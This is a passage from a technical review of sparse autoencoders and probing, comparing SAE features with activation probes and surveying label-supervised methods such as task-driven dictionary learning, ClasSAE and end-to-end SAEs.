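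For their classifier, they added up each latent's values over all tokens in the text, set the total to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic probe to every latent in the SAE. The competing probe on activations used only the last token. An insult near the start of a message would enter the SAE features directly, but it would affect the last token's activation only if the model had carried the information forward. The totals also grow with the length of the text, which could help the SAE classifier when one class tends to have longer texts.

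Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much pooling matters while trying to explain an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. In that study, SAE features slightly outperformed activations when both were pooled by taking the maximum over tokens. This pooling suits SAE features better because a feature's maximum is the strongest appearance of its concept in the text. But if two tokens have activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), taking the maximum of each coordinate gives (3, 4), which need not mean anything.

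A fairer baseline learns which tokens to read. If $x_t$ is the activation of token $t$, the probe's score is

$$\sum_t w_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

where training sets both $q$, which determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$, which looks for the class.

| What the SAE probe sees | What the baseline sees | Share of data sets where the SAE wins |
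|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens | Last token or all tokens | 8.7% |

In the last row, validation data determined whether each method used pooling. The percentages correspond to one, nine and four wins out of 46 data sets, although the paper says it used 60, so these changes come from only a few tasks. Even so, they show that a mismatch in pooling can create most of an apparent advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared during the project once the team found a strong baseline.

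The advantage is also uneven within the work of Gallifant and colleagues. In one experiment on toxic text, the SAE features scored 0.85–0.90 across different amounts of training data, and the activations 0.80–0.85. But an appendix gives these macro F1 scores for toxicity detection across several languages, with the SAE features first and the activations second:

| Model | Test text | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
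|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 0.759, 0.772 | 0.794, 0.792 | 0.766, 0.765 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Translated into English | 0.763, 0.771 | 0.798, 0.794 | 0.771, 0.766 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Original | 0.754, 0.755 | 0.784, 0.770 | 0.751, 0.755 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Translated into English | 0.761, 0.761 | 0.778, 0.776 | 0.753, 0.747 |

The SAE features are ahead in seven of the 12 comparisons, but their average lead is less than 0.001.

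The number of latents also differed. A probe on a full code of 16,000 to 131,000 latents tests for linear readout, while the 113-task study tested for sparse readout. In the same appendix, probes on ten latents did worse than the full code at layers 9 and 20 of the 9B model (0.72 and 0.76 on the original text) but better at layer 31 (0.79). Using 50 latents gave the same scores to two decimal places. So the extra latents sometimes help, but they are unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The conversion to zeros and ones is also unlikely to explain it, since it gave no significant improvement when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

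How much pooling can help depends on the task. Smith and colleagues gained little from it, and suggest this is because the model gathers information about harmful intent at the token that ends the user's message. Reading every token could matter much more for a property whose information the model does not gather there.

### Does better reconstruction give better probes?

SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, includes a sparse probing test and SAEs of many designs trained on the same activations, so researchers can test whether progress on reconstruction has also improved classification. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs with 16,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs gave slightly better probes using 16 latents, but the trend was not statistically significant. According to *Takeaways From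 Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, newer designs do reconstruct better at a given sparsity, so reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

Among the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, those with a higher L0 (more latents active per input) gave better probes, and a higher L0 normally lowers reconstruction error too. The total number of latents hardly mattered. A strict limit on active latents may force the SAE to leave out or absorb concepts that a class depends on, which would explain why a higher L0 helps, but the probing scores cannot confirm this.

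Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a more radical change to the method, DL-FISTA, which does sparse coding without an encoder. It had done well on their small artificial data sets, and they compared it with SAEs on eight text-classification data sets from SAEBench. The table gives the average accuracy of a logistic probe.

| Model | Latents | DL-FISTA | SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
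| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight data sets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. The lead over the SAE is consistent enough to suggest a real difference. The lead over raw activations is 0.17 points in both models, or fewer than two extra correct answers per thousand. The SAE scored higher than raw activations on one data set, a collection of news articles (94.62% to 94.55%), contrary to the paper's conclusion that SAE codes never do better. That difference is well within the margin of error.

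These experiments do not show why DL-FISTA does better, because it changes both the dictionary and the method for finding codes. They also do not test unseen combinations of concepts, where sparse coding had its largest advantage in artificial data. The team notes that no public benchmark for natural text deliberately withholds combinations in this way.

### Neutrinos and photographs

Physical measurements can supply more exact labels than text can. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that estimates the direction a neutrino came from, using pulses of light recorded by IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. The team trained an SAE on the model's 256-dimensional final activation, with 1,024 latents, of which 16 were active on average. They chose the SAE's settings by reconstruction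 and related checks that used no labels.

They defined classes directly from the detector's records. For example, an event is "clean" if pulses flagged as not fully recorded make up less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its total charge. They searched for latents matching these classes on one set of events and tested them on another. They also controlled for related properties and repeated the search with independently trained SAEs. Latents related to detector quality, brightness and geometry passed these tests.

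Yet removing or overwriting those latents left the model's direction estimates almost unchanged, so a latent can match a class that the model barely uses for its main task. The team then trained a new output on the same activations to predict the error of each direction estimate, and this output did depend on the quality and brightness latents. The fifth of events it rated most reliable had a median error of 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when the team selected events using the best single detector measurement. The SAE helped the team notice useful information, but the new output read the activations directly, so the experiment does not show that latents are better inputs for a classifier.

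*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) trains TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on three image models' activations for photographs and fits linear probes to the latents. It then removes the latents with the largest probe weights for a class and measures how much accuracy the probe loses on that class. A large drop means the probe relies heavily on a few latents.

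They wanted to predict this drop without labels. Their score takes pairs of images that activate the same latent and divides the number of latents active for both images by the number active for either. If one image activates latents 1, 2 and 3 and the other activates 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is 2/4. For CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, this score was more strongly associated with the drop in accuracy than an earlier score based on how similar the images' activations were.

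However, a high overlap does not guarantee that a latent matches a class. A latent that merges two concepts would score well if the concepts always appeared together. Conversely, a latent that fired on every red object and nothing else could score poorly, because red cars and red apples have little else in common.

### What a failed probe reveals about the formal conditions

If a few latents cannot predict a label, the cause could be the label, the SAE or the labelled examples. Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for their result, each corresponding to the failure of a different assumption.

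| Possible explanation | Assumption that would fail |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple function of a few of the model's concepts | The label is one concept or a short union |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form | Direction and activation recovery |
| Some relevant concepts have no atom at all | The dictionary covers the concepts that matter |
| Accidental patterns have latents that are just as good | The labelled examples distinguish the class from its correlates |

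They suspect a mixture. Telling these apart would require knowing the true concepts, so the experiments cannot test restricted isometry of the true directions, the richness of concept combinations or the prevalence condition of Peng and colleagues. Even a successful probe would not confirm those conditions, because a latent can match a label by firing on something else that co-occurs with it.

The linear probe on activations was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks, so superposition did not prevent a linear readout of harmful intent on these data. An SAE therefore had almost no room to improve accuracy on this task, however well it recovered the concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues raise the possibility that even the model's true concepts might be only slightly better inputs for a probe than its activations. Researchers can test this with artificial data, and in experiments by Barin-Pacela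 and colleagues, the true dictionary gave a large advantage on unseen combinations. It is unknown whether natural text contains many such cases.

### Finding concepts nobody has labelled

In an earlier paper (2025), Peng and colleagues argued that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. A researcher who can label examples of a concept can train a probe to detect it directly. An SAE doesn't need labels, so it can at least provide a list of candidate concepts when the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

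The negative studies contain some of the best evidence for this view. When Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found that one of the best responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and other formatting differences before their main comparison, and these fixes probably helped the linear probe as well. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone without reading through the data.

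Kantamneni and colleagues found similar cases. In a data set of human and AI-written text, a latent that responded mainly to full stops had an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts were more likely to end with one. In CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text fired on many sentences that were wrongly labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the original labels. On those disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a logistic probe trained on the original labels did. But its overall accuracy was about the same as the probe's, so it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences.

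But these discoveries did not require an SAE. When the team applied an ordinary logistic probe for AI-written text to 2.8 million tokens of other text, the probe responded most strongly to punctuation. The logistic probe trained on CoLA also picked out mislabelled sentences. However, the team tried this simpler method only after making both discoveries with the SAE, and it is easier to use when one already knows what to find.

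The descriptions of latents can also mislead. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who searched the descriptions for "Italy" would have missed it.

In all these text examples, the researchers used labels to decide which latents to inspect. They found an unexpected reason why a known label was predictable, which is a narrower achievement than finding new concepts from unlabelled data alone. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs still have an advantage in finding such reasons. A linear probe combines everything that predicts the label into a single direction, while an SAE can separate punctuation, topic and style into latents that someone can check one at a time.

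## Training autoencoders with labels

Adding a label loss can change what an autoencoder learns even when its reconstruction error stays the same. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Both autoencoders in a pair used a ResNet-34 network and the same settings. One learned only to reconstruct, while the other also had a linear classifier attached to its code and a loss that penalized wrong class predictions. Accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90% at the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images. Non-linear probes also did much better on the label-trained codes, so a slightly more flexible classifier would not make up the difference.

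The network trained with labels classified well, as expected, and the label loss did not make its reconstructions worse. Squared error therefore did not determine which code the network learned, even though the possible codes differ greatly in how well they classify. The experiment does not show that training without labels could find the better code.

### When labels cost nothing

The linear case shows why this is possible. Suppose an autoencoder has 500 latents, the weakest direction it keeps carries 0.02% of the variance, and a class direction it drops carries 0.01%. Swapping the two raises the reconstruction error by 0.01% of the variance. Nine such swaps, enough for ten classes, would raise it by 0.09%, which would be hard to notice. With a few more latents, the code could keep both sets of directions without raising the error.

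A flexible non-linear encoder can do this even more easily. If it can predict the class from the image, it can encode the class in ten spare latents that the decoder doesn't have to use.

The two goals conflict when the code is too small for both. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a one-latent code that keeps the class axis and drops the nuisance axis has a reconstruction error of 4 instead of 1.01. The label loss can still make the code keep the class axis, as Theorem 1 showed for the linear joint loss, but reconstruction gets much worse. In an SAE, the limit is often on the number of latents that may fire. If only 40 may fire, a latent that fires mainly to signal the class takes the place of one that could have reduced the error.

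Balestriero and LeCun conclude that a large enough autoencoder will include the useful features by the end of training. They are right that a large enough linear autoencoder retains these features. But a non-linear encoder could still store the class in a form that a linear probe can't read, as in the parity code.

Other experiments found smaller gains. Gogna and Majumdar (2019), in *Discriminative Autoencoder for Feature Extraction*, added a linear label penalty to autoencoders for handwritten digits and classified each code by its nearest neighbour. Across five versions of MNIST, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points with linear encoders and by 0.9 to 4.9 points with non-linear ones. On rotated digits with photographic backgrounds, accuracy with the linear encoder rose only from 52.2% to 53.5%, despite the ample room for improvement. This may be because they stacked linear layers,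 which still gives a linear encoder.

### Reconstructing a different example

Labels can also change the target. In *Learning Discriminative Features with Class Encoder*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to take one image and output another of the same class. Since the other image could be any member of the class, the output with the lowest squared error is the class average.

This guarantees that the independence assumption of Lee and colleagues holds, because two images drawn at random from the same class have nothing in common except the class. By their argument, a linear classifier can then recover the class from the ideal output, under the same condition on the class averages. The drawback is that the ideal output contains no other information about the image.

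When the team added this loss to an ordinary classifier on MNIST, the error rate fell by about 0.1 points, within the reported variation. The loss helped more with face recognition, where the network predicted another photograph's features instead of its pixels. In the strictest verification test, which allowed one false match in a thousand, the success rate rose from 38.6% to 57.2%.

### Sending the label error through a sparse code

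Researchers were training sparse dictionaries with labels well before SAEs became popular. *Supervised Dictionary Learning* (2008) let classes share atoms, whereas earlier work had used a separate dictionary for each class. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2010) then gave a general method with exact gradients.

Their problem has two levels. The inner level finds the sparse code for a given dictionary $D$:

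$$h(x,D) = \arg\min_h\ \tfrac12\lVert x-Dh\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert h\rVert_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\lVert h\rVert_2^2$$

The outer problem minimises the average label loss $\ell(y, W, h(x,D))$ over the dictionary $D$ and the classifier weights $W$. Reconstruction error appears only in the inner problem, so the best dictionary is the one that gives the lowest label loss.

The difficulty is that a small change in $D$ can switch a latent on or off, and the code has no derivative at that point. But while the set $A$ of active latents and their signs $s_A$ stay the same, the code has a simple formula:

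$$h_A = (D_A^\top D_A + \lambda_2 I)^{-1}(D_A^\top x - \lambda_1 s_A)$$

This is smooth in $D$. If the inputs have a probability density, the switching points have probability zero and don't affect the average loss, so the average loss has a gradient everywhere. This is their Proposition 1, which needs $\lambda_2 > 0$. With a single active atom $d$ of length one and a positive latent, the derivative of the latent with respect to the atom is

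$$\frac{x - 2hd}{1+\lambda_2}$$

Gradient descent therefore turns the atom towards inputs on which a larger latent would lower the label loss, and away from inputs on which a larger latent would raise the loss. An atom gets no gradient from an input on which its latent is inactive, so labels can reshape active latents but can't directly activate a silent one.

On handwritten digits, the effect was large. The table gives test error in per cent, with a separate dictionary for each digit.

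| Atoms per dictionary | MNIST, trained without labels | MNIST, trained with labels | USPS, trained without labels | USPS, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.27 | 0.96 | 8.02 | 3.64 |
| 100 | 3.92 | 0.73 | 6.03 | 3.09 |
| 200 | 2.95 | 0.57 | 5.13 | 2.88 |
| 300 | 2.36 | 0.54 | 4.58 | 2.84 |

A dictionary of 50 atoms trained with labels did better than one of 300 atoms trained without them. The advantage of using labels shrinks as dictionaries grow, as expected from the argument about capacity. Labels helped much less in distinguishing small patches of paintings by Bruegel from patches of imitations, raising accuracy from 51.9% to 54.0%, with a spread of about two points on each figure.

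Mairal and colleagues still used reconstruction, starting from a dictionary trained without labels because supervised training could give poor results from a bad starting point. When few labels were available, they mixed the reconstruction and label losses, beginning with reconstruction alone and gradually moving to the label loss. With 300 labelled digits and the rest unlabelled, the best error rate was 5.81%.

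### Reconstruction as a regulariser

Le, Patterson and White (2018), in *Supervised autoencoders*, asked whether reconstruction helps a classifier that already has labels. Their argument uses uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any other input can change when one training example is replaced and the model is retrained. If the change is always small, the classifier cannot depend heavily on single examples, and its error on new data will be close to its training error.

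They study a linear encoder $F$ with two linear outputs, $W_p$ for the label and $W_r$ for the reconstruction. The proof has three main steps:

- Squared error is strongly curved, so two encoders trained on almost the same data must give similar reconstructions of a representative set of $n$ examples.
- Every input is close to a weighted sum of those examples, so the two encoders must also give similar reconstructions of any new input.
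- By assumption, the label loss changes by at most $\sigma_p$ times the change in the reconstruction.

If the weighted sums are exact, the bound in their Theorem 1 simplifies to

$$\frac{2\,a\,r\,n\,\sigma_p(\sigma_r+\sigma_p)}{c\,t}$$

where $t$ is the number of training examples and $a$, $r$, $c$ and $\sigma_r$ are constants that depend on the data and the reconstruction loss. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights also gives a bound that shrinks like $1/t$, but it pulls all the weights towards zero. Reconstruction need not do that.

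The strength of the guarantee depends on the third step. With one latent, $\sigma_p$ is proportional to the classifier's weight on it divided by the decoder's weight. If the classifier relies on a latent that the decoder hardly uses, with weights of 1 and 0.01, then $\sigma_p$ is 100 times as large as with equal weights, and the bound is up to 10,000 times as large. So the guarantee is strong only when the label depends on features that also matter for reconstruction. Stability also doesn't imply accuracy, because a code full of nuisance variation could be very stable and still classify badly on both old and new data.

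Le and colleagues report in *Supervised autoencoders* (2018) that adding reconstruction never hurt performance in their experiments and sometimes improved it significantly. A reviewer commented on the paper's NIPS review page that the benefit was most notable in models with more capacity, where the extra capacity went to fitting the reconstruction instead of overfitting the labels. *Target-Embedding Autoencoders for Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) uses a related stability argument.

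### ClasSAE

Most users of SAEs train without labels and then search for latents that match the classes they care about. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) builds the matching into training. It adds a feature-class affinity matrix $M$, with a row for each latent and a column for each class. An entry $M_{ic}$ near 1 means that latent $i$ is assigned to class $c$. The entries must add up to a fixed total, which limits the number of assignments, but one latent may be assigned to many classes and another to only one.

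For each input, the method calculates the share of active latents that claim each class. If 380 latents are active and 285 of them claim "Siamese cat", that class scores 0.75. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2 - \mu\, s_y(x), \qquad s_c(x) = \frac{1}{\hat k}\sum_i p_i(x)\, M_{ic}$$

along with a standard term that revives unused latents. Here $y$ is the true class, $\hat k$ is the number of active latents, and $p_i$ is a smooth version of "latent $i$ is active". The smoothing allows gradients to reach latents just below the cut-off as well as active ones. Training therefore adjusts the table to fit the latents and the encoder to fit the table. The score ignores how strongly latents fire, and an inactive latent that claims the class doesn't count against it.

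Proposition 1 describes the best table for a fixed encoder. Let $\bar A_{ic}$ be the average share of class $c$'s active latents that latent $i$ accounts for. The loss is linear in the table, so the best use of the budget is to put a 1 at each of the largest values of $\bar A$ and a 0 everywhere else. For example:

| Latent | Cats | Dogs | Lorries | Claims with a budget of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
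| Fur | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | cats, dogs |
| Wheels | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | lorries |
| Whiskers | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | cats |
| Outdoors | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 | none |

If the "outdoors" latent could claim a fifth class, it would claim lorries. This rule rewards latents for firing often on a class, whether or not they distinguish it from other classes. The paper also describes the rule as a threshold on pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a latent fires on the class with how often it fires overall. But the threshold varies with the overall rate in a way that cancels this comparison, so a latent that fired on every image would claim every class while carrying no information about any of them. The version used in the experiments avoids this by making the true class compete with the others, but Proposition 1 does not strictly apply to that version.

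The proposition also implies that training can suppress latents for features that are rare in every class. Suppose a latent detects red collars, which appear in 2% of the photographs of every dog breed. Its values of $\bar A$ are all small, so it might not claim any class, however accurate it is. In that case, it lowers the true class's score whenever it fires, and training pushes the encoder to suppress it. A latent for a rare breed is less likely to be suppressed, because it fires on most images of that breed and the averages are taken within each class.

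Stępień and colleagues acknowledge this prediction but say that they do not observe it and that the rare features with claims still look sharp. They suggest that joint training never settles at the fixed-encoder optimum, though they are unsure whether that fully explains the discrepancy. One can't tell from the surviving features whether others disappeared.

### Results on CLIP embeddings

The experiments used CLIP's 768-dimensional embeddings of ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, with 16,384 latents and a target of about 380 active. They compared three versions of the method: one that also passes the reconstruction error through the smooth selection, a "hard" one that doesn't, and one that uses an L1 penalty instead of a limit on active latents. A control used shuffled labels.

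To classify an image, they scored each class by the share of active latents assigned to it. For ordinary SAEs, they built a similar table from the labels after training. They also used targeted probe perturbation (TPP), a test from SAEBench in which higher scores are better. TPP removes the latents most associated with a class and checks whether a probe for that class loses accuracy while probes for other classes do not.

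| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy | TPP, 20 latents | TPP, 200 latents | TPP, 600 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 0.2% | 0.450 | 0.266 | 0.051 |
| TopK | 97.0% | 61.1% | 0.423 | 0.304 | 0.067 |
| JumpReLU | 98.6% | 67.8% | 0.102 | 0.463 | 0.281 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 89.9% | 76.0% | 0.428 | 0.465 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE | 93.4% | 75.0% | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE, hard | 91.0% | 78.9% | 0.064 | 0.479 | 0.517 |
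| ClasSAE, L1 | 86.4% | 79.9% | 0.011 | 0.394 | 0.474 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 97.7% | 0.1% | 0.453 | 0.272 | 0.052 |

Labels clearly worsened reconstruction here, unlike in the paired autoencoders. The unexplained variance rose from 2.7% with BatchTopK to 6.6% with the first version of ClasSAE, which keeps the same number of latents active. Shuffled labels did not produce this increase, so the class information caused it, not the added components.

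The gain in accuracy is harder to judge. BatchTopK's 0.2% is barely above guessing, while the closely related TopK reaches 61.1%, so BatchTopK codes probably contain class information that the scoring method fails to detect. The fairest comparison is between the two SAEs with an L1 penalty, where labels raised accuracy by 3.9 points. The ordinary L1 version beats the first version of ClasSAE. The results also omit the accuracy of a linear probe on the original embeddings, the baseline that SAEs without labels usually failed to beat.

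ClasSAE does much worse when the test removes only 20 latents. The team attributes this to the test's sensitivity to the number removed, since their model needs more latents to represent a class. That need is a drawback for anyone who wants a sparse readout, and it follows from the loss, which is lowest when every active latent is associated with the true class. Each latent is associated with 40 classes on average, so each class has about 655 latents. ClasSAE improves a kind of linear readout by spreading each class over more latents.

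The claims generalize to new images. For the hard version, the claims learned in training matched those calculated from held-out images with an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary L1 SAE and 0.01 for shuffled labels. The hard version used all of its latents, compared with 71% for BatchTopK. It took about an hour to train, while the ordinary SAEs took under ten minutes.

These features are unlikely to be a unique set of underlying concepts. Recovering 380 active concepts out of 16,384 would take about 2,860 dimensions by the rough threshold from the synthetic experiments, but the embeddings have only 768. Stępień and colleagues describe SAEmnesia, the closest earlier method, as first training an ordinary SAE and then collapsing each class onto one latent. This method directly targets a single-latent match but doesn't allow classes to share latents.

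### Using the model's outputs instead of labels

A network's own behaviour can also guide training. Braun and colleagues proposed end-to-end SAEs in 2024. They replace an activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat x$, run the rest of the model, and penalise the difference between the two output distributions, $p(\cdot \mid x)$ and $p(\cdot \mid \hat x)$. For small errors, this penalty is approximately

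$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid\hat x)\big) \approx \tfrac12(\hat x-x)^\top G(x)\,(\hat x-x)$$

where $G$ measures how sensitive the output is to each direction. In effect, it is a squared error that counts some directions more than others. If a nuisance direction has variance 4 and sensitivity 0.1, and a class direction has variance 1 and sensitivity 1, their scores in a one-latent linear autoencoder are 0.4 and 1. The autoencoder keeps the class direction, which ordinary reconstruction would drop.

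End-to-end training helps only with classes that affect the model's output. For example, the neutrino model's direction estimates hardly depended on the latents for detector quality, so training an SAE end to end would have done little to make it learn them. The reconstruction could also produce the right output through different internal steps, so Braun and colleagues also tried matching activations in later layers. The method doesn't solve absorption either, because absorbed and separate codes that rebuild the same activation produce the same output, and only the L1 penalty then determines which code the SAE learns.

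Gradient-informed dictionaries use an approximation that takes less compute. If $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation, removing latent $i$ changes the loss by roughly $-h_i\,(w_i\cdot g)$, where $h_i$ is the latent's value and $w_i$ is its atom. A latent with value 3 and $w_i\cdot g = 0.1$ has an effect of size 0.3, while one with value 1 and $w_i\cdot g = 0.9$ has an effect of size 0.9. Ordinary TopK with one active latent keeps the first because its value is larger. Olmo and colleagues (2024) used gradients when selecting the active latents, which favours the second. Karvonen (2025) found that adding the output penalty only in a short final stage of training gave improvements similar to those of full end-to-end training.

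### Whether the features still count as discovered

| What guides training | What it assumes | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A label loss | Someone knows the relevant classes | Concepts unrelated to them |
| Another example of the same class | Only differences between classes matter | Variation within a class |
| ClasSAE's table of claims | Many active latents can serve the class | Concepts that are uncommon in every class |
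| The model's outputs | Later layers use the relevant concepts | Information the model holds but does not use |
| Gradients | A latent's effect is roughly linear | Effects that appear only with large changes |

A latent's match with a class is not a discovery if training rewarded the match. A ReLU latent can separate any class that a linear probe can, by using the probe's weights and threshold. Like the probe, such a latent shows that the class can be read from the activation, but not that the class is one of the model's own concepts. The near-zero score with shuffled labels shows that ClasSAE finds real class structure in CLIP's embeddings, but a probe could have shown that too.

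Features trained with labels can reveal information that the labels leave out. Stępień and colleagues trained ClasSAE on activations for small patches of photographs, giving every patch the label of the whole image. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, latents associated with "Siamese cat" responded to the cat's patches and latents associated with a terrier breed responded to the dog's, although no label gave the animals' positions. This evidence comes from only one photograph. A stronger test would be to label half the classes during training, then check whether latents for the other half emerge and whether they match their classes better or worse than latents in an ordinary SAE do.

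End-to-end features can more reasonably be called discoveries because nobody chooses the categories in advance, but the training objective still affects which features the SAE learns. If an end-to-end SAE has no latent for a class, the model may lack that concept, or the concept may have little effect on the outputs used in training.
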